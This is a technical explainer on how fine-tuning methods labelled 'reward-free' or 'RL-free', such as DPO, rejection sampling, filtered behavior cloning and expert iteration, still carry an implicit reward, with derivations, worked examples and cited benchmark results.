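# Implicit reward in fine-tuning methods that are called reward-free

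## What "reward-free" means and which methods are called that

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning then trains it on far less data to answer questions, follow instructions or reason well. In one family of fine-tuning methods, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces responses, a person or a program gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward responses more probable. Since 2023, researchers have described several other methods as "reward-free" or "RL-free".

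The best known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls it "a simple RL-free algorithm" that needs no explicit reward modeling. Yet the paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and its text says that the trained network represents both the language model and an implicit reward. The two descriptions are compatible because "reward" has several meanings. DPO has no separate reward software and no reward step in its training loop, but it does have a mathematical function that training increases, which can also be called a reward.

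### Policies, rewards and verdicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy, written π(y|x), or π_θ(y|x) when the model's adjustable parameters θ matter. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before the training step in question.

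Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given responses. Its loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where D is a data set of prompts with responses to imitate and E stands for the average over it. Every response in D counts the same. If D contains a bad answer, the model learns to imitate it along with the good ones.

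A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to a response y to a prompt x. It may be a few lines of code or a reward model, which is a separate network trained to compute the number. A verifier is a procedure that gives only pass or fail, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known one. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a verifier instead of a reward model for programming problems. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise.

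A verdict, which is a broader term than those above, is a judgement of a particular response or pair of responses that affects what the model trains on. Examples include a rater's choice between two answers, a reward model's score, and the result of a unit test.

### The pipeline behind the labels

The labels "reward-free" and "RL-free" distinguish methods from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to get a model that can follow a user's question. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only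 on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Finally, the language model responds to another set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an RL algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the scores to update the language model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for the RL step.

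The RL step has this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy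 may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy, π\*, gives each response a probability equal to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because, for any policy π, the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

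Nobody can use this solution directly on a language model, since Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Practitioners move towards it in small steps instead, along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

J(θ) is the expected reward of the model with parameters θ, and ∇_θ gives the direction of parameter change in which the quantity after it rises fastest. The prompt x comes from a data set D, the response y is a fresh sample from the current model, and r(x, y) is its reward. In practice, a training program samples responses, scores them, and changes the parameters to raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its score. To apply the KL penalty, the program subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward when it computes the score. PPO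 also keeps each step small.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A check passes A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 90%, so the model's most common answer is the least likely to pass. The same answer can pass once and fail the next time, as it might if a different rater judged each sample and the raters disagreed. An answer sampled from the model passes with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.43.

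Take the pass rate as the reward. The closed-form solution then gives these policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Optimum with β = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the penalty is large relative to the rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1, so A remains the most common answer. With β = 0.2, most of the probability moves to C. A keeps some probability at any positive β because the solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive factor. This also means that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

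The policy gradient reaches a similar result gradually. Suppose the three probabilities come from three adjustable scores, one per answer, which the model exponentiates and normalizes. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. For A that is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.43) = −0.115, for B it is +0.021, and for C it is +0.094. The first step therefore lowers A's score, raises C's, and raises B's very slightly. Once the average reward rises above 0.5, B is below average and its score starts to fall too. Without the penalty, nearly all the probability ends up on C.

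### How the labels spread

Rafailov and colleagues used "RL-free" to make a point about engineering. They argued that RLHF is complex and often unstable, and that it requires training several models and sampling from one of them throughout the RL step. DPO replaces the reward model and the RL step with a single classification-style loss on a fixed data set.

The second label, "reward-free", was in print by 2024. Xu and colleagues divided alignment from human feedback into "reward-based" methods, which train a reward model and then run an algorithm such as PPO, and "reward-free" methods, which "eliminate the explicit use of a reward function". Their main example of a reward-free method is DPO, which did worse than PPO in their experiments. They count both classes as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The works they cite as reward-free include *RAFT* (2023), even though its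 full name is "reward ranked finetuning" and it uses a reward function to choose its training data.

Later papers adopted these terms, often with the same tension within a single paper. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) classes DPO and three related methods as RL-free but introduces DPO as an "offline reinforcement learning method". *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) calls DPO reward-free, then traces one of DPO's weaknesses to its reliance on implicit reward signals. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) calls DPO the "RL-free alternative" to PPO. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also refers to "RL-free alternatives", though it sorts reward models into explicit and implicit ones.

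Both labels are still in use in 2026, but their definitions have drifted. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use "reward-free" to mean having no explicit reward model. This is a narrower claim than having no explicit reward function, since a set of unit tests is a reward function but not a model. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, apply the term to methods that do away with "multiple reward scores for output preferences". They include BoNBoN, which trains a model to reproduce the best of n sampled responses. But they also describe best-of-n sampling as taking the highest-scoring of the n responses, so BoNBoN seems to need some kind of scores or ranking.

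### Three claims under one label

"Reward-free" can mean that a method has no reward model, that it has no reinforcement learning loop, or that no person or system judges the outputs. Some actual training runs fit one of these meanings but not another.

The programming experiments of Xu and colleagues had an RL loop but no reward model, because test cases supplied the reward. Methods that filter samples by score can instead use a reward model without an RL loop. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey about image generators, says they "bypass traditional RL entirely" while a reward model filters or ranks the data for fine-tuning. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a closely related procedure, also alternates between generating samples and fine-tuning, using a learned reward function. But *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classifies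 ReST as an RLHF algorithm, and Lambert treats rejection sampling in general as the most basic RLHF technique.

DPO can be used with a learned reward model. In one set of experiments, Xu and colleagues had the current model write new responses, used a reward model to label the better response in each pair, ran DPO on the labeled pairs, and repeated the cycle up to four times. They used the ordinary DPO loss throughout.

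| Training run | Separate reward model | Policy-gradient loop | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | reward model fitted to human choices |
| PPO on programming problems | no | yes | test cases |
| SFT on the highest-scoring samples | usually | no | reward model or other scoring rule |
| DPO on human comparisons | no | no | human choices |
| Iterative DPO with machine labels | yes | no | reward model |

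The middle column is the least clear-cut, because iterative DPO and repeated filtering also cycle through sampling, judging and training. Someone who defines reinforcement learning by that cycle would write "yes" in every row but the fourth. The last column has an entry in every row, though a newcomer who took "reward-free" literally would expect it to be empty for at least some of these runs.

### The five methods

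Besides DPO, the methods described as working without reward or without reinforcement learning are mainly those that select responses and then run SFT on them. Four of these have their own names, although the boundaries between them are loose and sometimes vary by author.

- Rejection sampling draws several responses to each prompt from the model, has a reward model or verifier judge them, and runs SFT on the ones that do best. In the version that *RAFT* describes, the developer samples K responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes on it, and starts again with the new model.
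- Filtered behavior cloning begins with recorded behavior, which may come from people, from other models or from the model in training ("behavior cloning" is the term in robotics and control for supervised imitation of such records). The developer throws out the records that ended badly and trains on the rest.
- Expert iteration uses search or heavy sampling to find better answers than the model usually gives, and then trains the model to give those answers directly. The next round of search starts from the improved model.
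- Self-taught reasoning, or STaR, has the model write out its reasoning before each answer and runs SFT on the reasoning that led to the known correct answer. Where the model fails, the developer shows it the correct answer, asks for reasoning that arrives there, and adds the successful attempts to the training data.
- DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label on the preferred one. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, each measured against the reference model's probability for it.

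## How keeping only good samples acts as a reward

In one round of rejection sampling, the step that trains the model on the kept responses contains no reward. In his textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert describes its loss as the same one used in instruction tuning. The responses are judged earlier, when the training data is chosen, and for a single round one can work out exactly what reward function that choice amounts to.

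The model in the earlier example answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the check passes these answers 20%, 50% and 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, about 500 are A, 300 are B and 200 are C. The check passes 100 of the As, 150 of the Bs and 180 of the Cs, and the developer discards the other 570. Of the 430 answers that remain, 23% are A, 35% are B and 42% are C. SFT gives each of the 430 the same weight, but training on them still makes C more common and A rarer.

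### The first gradient step

Let v(x, y) be 1 if a sampled response passes and 0 if it fails. An average over the kept responses equals an average over all the samples, with failures counted as zero, divided by the fraction that passed. Call that fraction p̄. SFT on the kept responses therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\bar p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[v(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

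The policy gradient with v as the reward differs from the SFT gradient in two ways. It lacks the factor 1/p̄, which changes only the length of the step, and it uses responses from the current model instead of the reference model. Before the first step these are the same model, so the two gradients point in the same direction. SFT on fresh, filtered samples therefore begins as reinforcement learning with a selection reward, which is one for a kept response and zero for a discarded one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, also treats this kind of filtering as a reward. Its appendix writes several training methods in a common form and gives the reward function for rejection sampling as a rule, "whether the answer is correct or not".

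The three-answer example confirms the match. If the probabilities come from three adjustable scores, the SFT gradient for each score is the answer's share of the kept data minus its current probability, which is −0.267 for A, +0.049 for B and +0.219 for C. Multiplying these by p̄ = 0.43 gives −0.115, +0.021 and +0.094, the same as the policy gradient values from earlier.

The two methods diverge after the first step. SFT keeps training on the same 430 answers, and its gradient reaches zero once the model gives A, B and C in the same proportions as the data. At that point, the policy gradient is still about −0.09 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.13 for C. It is negative for B because the average pass rate has risen to about 0.60, which is above B's pass rate.

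Using the single constant 1/p̄ for all prompts also requires the developer to keep every passing response. If she keeps exactly one per prompt, each prompt's gradient is divided by that prompt's own pass rate. A prompt the model gets right 5% of the time then counts as much as one it gets right 95% of the time, so hard prompts weigh more than they would in the ordinary policy gradient.

### What one ideal round does

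Write p(y) for the pass rate of response y to a given prompt. The reference model produces y with probability π_ref(y|x), and a fraction p(y) of those samples pass, so the share of y in the kept data is proportional to the product of the two. The SFT loss is smallest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training data. With unlimited samples and a network flexible enough to fit them, one round gives

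$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(y)}{\bar p}, \qquad \bar p = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(y)$$

where p̄ is now the average pass rate on this prompt. The new probability is the old one times the response's pass rate relative to the average.

The average pass rate cannot fall. Under the new policy it is the sum of π_new(y|x) p(y), which equals the sum of π_ref(y|x) p(y)² divided by p̄. Subtracting the old average gives

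$$\bar p_{\text{new}} - \bar p = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(y)^2 - \bar p^{\,2}}{\bar p} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p} \;\ge\; 0$$

The numerator is the variance of the pass rate over the reference model's responses. It is never negative, because a variance is an average of squares, and it is zero only when all the responses have the same pass rate. In the example, the variance is 0.072. Dividing by 0.43 gives a gain of 0.17, which raises the average from 0.43 to about 0.60.

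*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of both results. Reward-weighted regression is an RL algorithm from before the era of language models. It samples from the current policy and fits a new policy to the samples by supervised learning, weighting each sample by the reward that followed it. Rejection sampling is the special case in which each weight is either one or zero.

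The variance formula also explains a control experiment that Lambert recommends. The developer pairs each run that selects responses by reward with a second run that selects the same number at random. Random selection gives every response the same chance, so the variance is zero and an ideal round would change nothing. If the reward-selected run does no better than the random one, the reward model or the samples gave no useful signal on those prompts.

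In practice, a round of training falls well short of what the formula predicts. If a check always gives the same result for the same response, as a comparison with a known final answer does, every p(y) is 0 or 1, and the formula predicts a pass rate of 100% after a single round. Actual pass rates are lower because developers draw only a handful of samples per prompt and the network generalizes from them imperfectly. A prompt on which every sample fails adds nothing to the training data.

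### Two reward functions for one filter

In the policy-gradient sense, the reward of a response is its average verdict, p(y). There is a second way to find a method's reward function, which starts from the finished model. The KL-penalized objective has the optimum π\* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and solving this for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

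The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The first term is the log-ratio reward, which can be computed for any pair of models from before and after training. It is the reward for which the later model would be the exact optimum.

For one ideal round of filtering with β = 1, the log-ratio reward is log p(y) − log p̄, or just log p(y) if we drop the constant log p̄. The same filter therefore has a reward of p(y), the pass rate, when we derive it from the first gradient step, and log p(y) when we derive it from the model at the end of the round.

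| Answer | Pass rate | Log of pass rate | Probability before | Probability after one ideal round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Both functions rank the answers in the same order, but the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B on the pass-rate scale and smaller on the log scale. A response that never passes has a log-ratio reward of minus infinity, and an ideal round removes it completely, which no finite reward can do under a KL penalty. The filter here is also stronger than KL-penalized RL with the pass rate as reward and the same β, which left A as the most common answer at 0.38. *Rejection Sampling Based Fine Tuning Secretly Performs PPO* (Anil, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2025) similarly connects rejection sampling to KL-constrained RL for diffusion models.

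When the filter uses scores, the rule that decides which responses to keep is also part of the reward function. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. One rule keeps the best response to each prompt, and another keeps the five best responses overall. The third prompt has responses scoring 0.9 and 0.7, and the fifth prompt's best response scores 0.6. The first rule keeps the 0.6 and discards the 0.7, and the second does the reverse, though the reward model's scores are the same.

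Keeping the best of K samples also discards the size of the differences between their scores, so only rank matters. If there are no ties, a response that outscores 90% of the model's other responses is kept from a group of four with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a median response is kept with probability of about 0.13. A response's rank depends on what else the model is likely to write, so the filter's reward function changes as the model improves, even if the reward model stays fixed.

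### A lower bound on expected reward

The gradient identity applies to the first step, and the one-round formula gives the ideal endpoint. For the training in between, Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. They credit the underlying connection to earlier work on reward-weighted regression.

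The argument begins by writing the expected reward of the current model as an average over the reference model's samples, with each sample weighted by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,v(x,y)\right]$$

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio, which is allowed because v is never negative, gives

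$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[v(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right] = \bar p\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y\in\text{kept}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Only the log π_θ term depends on the parameters, and its average over the kept responses is the negative of the SFT loss. Every reduction in the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

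The floor touches the true value only where u = 1, when the current model gives each kept response the same probability as the reference model did. *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016) observes that at this point the gradient of the bound is the ordinary policy gradient, which is the first-step identity again. As training moves the model away from the reference model, the bound gets looser. The three-answer example shows how loose:

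| Policy | True average pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| After one ideal round | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Always answers C | 0.90 | minus infinity |

SFT stops at the policy in the second row, where the bound is highest. The policy in the third row passes far more often, but its bound is lower than the starting policy's because the kept data contain 100 copies of A, which this policy rarely gives. From there, SFT would pull the model back towards the policy in the second row.

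Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each kept response by q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a distribution the developer may choose. The closer q is to the current model, the tighter the bound. Their method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), uses a slightly out-of-date copy of the model in training as q. In their example, a model chooses between two levers, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If the reference policy pulls both equally often, the kept data contain twice as many pulls of the better lever. Plain SFT on these data gives the levers probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, for a success rate of 5/6. With the weights, each increase in the probability of the better lever makes its examples count for more, and by the end of training the model pulls it every time. Dividing by π_ref corrects for how often the reference policy tried each lever, so the counts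 of successes act as success rates.

The weights can become extreme. For a long response, the ratio is a product of hundreds or thousands of per-token ratios, and a few examples can dominate training. Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights for this reason. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran repeated rounds of rejection sampling on math problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached an average accuracy of 52.3% on three benchmarks. Correcting for out-of-date samples with clipped ratios raised this to 56.1%, but using the ratios without clipping gave a worse result than no correction. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem with a method that weights each training response by the current model's own probability for it. On medical questions, the method lowered a model's average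 accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a KL penalty brought accuracy to 42.0%.

For their main language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions that another team had selected for quality and diversity from a pool of 59,000 questions. They compared their model with the other team's, which was trained on the same data by plain SFT.

| Training on the same 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
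|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems, amounts to only three more problems solved. Xiong and colleagues left this test out of their own evaluation because its results were too noisy. The experiment also does not test the bound under the conditions that the derivation assumes. A different model had written the solutions, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities, so they used the Qwen model they started from as the reference. The result still suggests that the weights can help.

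### When a filter lowers the reward behind it

The proof that a round cannot do harm applies only to the pass rate. Developers often care about a graded score and use a threshold to turn it into pass or fail. In that case, a round can lower the average score. *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, a post on the blog ml-notes, gives a counterexample with two actions. The first always earns 0.1. The second earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0. A policy that picks each action half the time earns 0.05 on average. Suppose the developer keeps only samples that earned more than 0.1. The only samples kept are those where the second action earned +1, so the trained policy always picks that action and its average reward falls from 0.05 to 0.

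Filtering raised the expected selection reward, which is the chance of clearing the threshold, from 0.25 to 0.5, as the variance argument implies it must. The expected score fell because the selection reward, unlike the score, gave no credit for a small certain gain and no penalty for a large loss.

Keeping only samples above a threshold can lower the average reward even when the threshold is zero and no reward is negative. In the post's second example, one action always earns 1, and the other earns nothing nine times out of ten but averages 10. Choosing them equally often earns 5.5 on average. Keeping every sample with a reward above zero leaves about ten samples of the first action for every one of the second, and training on those lowers the average to 1.8. Weighting the samples by their reward, as reward-weighted regression does, would instead raise it to about 9.2. That method can't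 use negative rewards, so a developer who has them must first add a constant. Štrupl and colleagues use only linear transformations like this one because they show that other increasing transformations can change which policy is best.

Both counterexamples depend on randomness in the score. If a response always receives the same score, an ideal round with a threshold cannot lower the average score on a prompt, because the mean of the scores above a threshold is at least the mean of all of them. The average can fall when the same response can receive different scores, for instance because raters disagree or an agent's action has uncertain results. The filter then keeps some responses that scored well only by chance.

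### What discarded failures would have added

Discussing their two-lever example, Qin and Springenberg say that SFT "cannot incorporate knowledge from failures". A discarded response has a reward of zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. RL can instead give failures a reward of −1, which directly lowers their probability.

On fresh samples, rewards of +1 and −1 give a policy gradient with the same expected direction as rewards of 1 and 0, but twice the length. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities must sum to one and a uniform push on all responses cancels out. The choice does matter in finite batches, especially when every response to a prompt fails. Rewards of 1 and 0 then produce no update from that prompt, while a reward of −1 pushes the model away from the responses it sampled.

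That push may do more harm than good. Xiong and colleagues compared several algorithms on the same math problems, using a verifier and four samples per prompt. One was GRPO, an RL method that scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt.

| Algorithm | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Rejection sampling with clipped ratios | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
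| Policy gradient with rewards of ±1 | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning: from Rejection Sampling to Reinforce" traces most of GRPO's advantage over the simple policy gradient to how it handles prompts on which all the samples fail. GRPO gives every response to such a prompt a score of zero, which in effect filters the prompt out. In the paper's experiments, training on these prompts did significant damage. Rejection sampling improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but training on successes alone quickly reduced the variety of the model's responses, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

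Failures are harder to use when the samples are old. The loss on a successful response can fall only until its probability reaches one, but lowering a failed response's probability can reduce the loss without limit, because the logarithm goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping the failures as a simple way to avoid the collapse that can follow. However, the remaining data keep the model close to the distribution they came from, so it can make only limited progress before the developer has to sample again.

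### Filtering recorded behavior

In robotics and control, filtered behavior cloning applies the same filter to recorded trajectories. A trajectory records the situations and actions in one attempt at a task, and its return is the sum of the rewards received. The filter keeps the trajectories with the highest returns, perhaps the top 10%. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as an imitation loss with a weight of one for trajectories whose return reaches a threshold and zero for the rest. These weights are the simplest form of the selection reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents filtered behavior cloning as a simple case of "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

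The reference policy here is whatever produced the recordings, and the learner may start from random parameters. Its first step is then not a policy gradient, but the ideal endpoint is the same, because the best fit to the kept data does not depend on where training began. Consistent with this, Qin and Springenberg found that on standard benchmark tasks, a network that first imitated all the recordings and then the top 10% performed about as well as one that trained on the top 10% from scratch.

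The one-round formula also applies to tasks with many steps, as long as each attempt ends in either success or failure. In each situation, an action's new probability is its old probability times the chance of eventual success after that action, divided by the average chance of success from that situation. The ml-notes post shows that the variance argument holds at every step, although its author had set out to prove the opposite, expecting that learning only from successes would reward actions that had merely been lucky.

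When returns are graded and a threshold decides which samples are kept, luck becomes a problem again. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues analyze policies that learn which actions tend to precede a given return and then act as if aiming for a high one. In one example, the first action always returns slightly less than 1, while the second returns 1 on rare occasions and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, even though its average return is much lower. A filter that kept only samples with a return of 1 would teach the same mistake.

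How much filtering helps depends on how much the recordings vary in quality. The table shows scores that Qin and Springenberg report for three simulated walking and running tasks, using data recorded while an RL agent was still learning. The third column is their own variant. It also starts from the top 10% of trajectories, but counts those in the top 5% twice and those in the top 2% three times, so the reward has several levels.

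| Task | Imitate everything | Imitate top 10% | Top 10%, weighted by quality | Best of four RL algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 36.6 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 45.5 |
| hopper | 18.1 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 95.0 |
| walker2d | 26.0 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 81.8 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement on hopper and walker2d, but the RL algorithms, which use the full range of rewards, still do better on all three. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that filtering falls short on such data because the 10% of trajectories that remain still vary too much in quality for simple imitation to be good enough.

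Filtering gains little when the data is uniformly good. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) tested it on a physical robot. In three of the four tasks, about 90% of the recorded attempts had succeeded with good scores, and imitating the top 90% scored slightly lower than imitating everything, though the differences were well within the variation between runs. Keeping the top 90% can raise the share of examples that pass the filter only from 0.9 to 1, and it discards a tenth of the data. A very strict filter can reduce performance far more. In a simulated kitchen task where all the recordings were successful, Qin and Springenberg found that imitating the full set scored 62.5 and imitating the top 5% scored 28.9.

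## Repeating the filter: expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

One round of filtering raises the pass rate by a limited amount, so developers usually repeat it, drawing each new batch of samples from the improved model. Game-playing programs used an earlier form of this alternation between finding better behavior and imitating it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*.

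### The expert and the apprentice

Anthony and colleagues trained a program to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The program has two parts. The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position and immediately assigns a probability to each move. The expert is Monte Carlo tree search, a much slower procedure that simulates thousands of continuations and favors moves that tend to win. Each iteration has four steps:

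1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, usually with 10,000 simulations per move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices by supervised learning.
4. The new apprentice steers the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

The third step is plain imitation, and its loss contains no game results:

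$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Here n(s, a) is the number of simulations in which the search tried move a from position s, and n(s) is the total for that position. The reward enters earlier, when the search chooses which move to explore next. It scores each move by adding several terms, the first of which is the average result of the simulated games that went through that move. Winning moves get more simulations, so the imitation loss depends on the game results through the counts. Anthony and colleagues present expert iteration as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes it as a version of approximate policy iteration, a standard family of RL methods.

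They also tried training the apprentice on only the expert's chosen move instead of the full counts. The two networks predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the one trained on the counts was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other. The counts show how close the alternatives were, and keeping only the best move discards that information.

The search guided by the network won 97% of games against the unguided search, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After further training, the program won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. DeepMind independently used the same method for Go in AlphaGo Zero.

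When a language model answers math questions, the expert is the model plus a check, and it draws responses until one passes. The first response to pass follows the distribution π_ref(y|x) p(y)/p̄, which is also the distribution of the data kept in a round of rejection sampling. The expert is slower than the model because it needs 1/p̄ attempts on average, or about 2.3 in the three-answer example, where p̄ is 0.43. SFT trains the model to imitate the expert's responses in a single attempt. The new model passes 60% of the time, so the next expert needs only about 1.7 attempts. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, draw the same parallel between their own method and expert iteration, with random sampling in place of tree search.

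### What several rounds add up to

One ideal round multiplies each response's probability by its pass rate and rescales. If the pass rates stay fixed, k rounds multiply by the pass rate k times:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(y)^k}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\;p(y')^k}$$

For the three answers, with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, this gives:

| Ideal rounds | A | B | C | Overall pass rate |
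|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

B gains in the first round, while its pass rate is above average, and loses after that.

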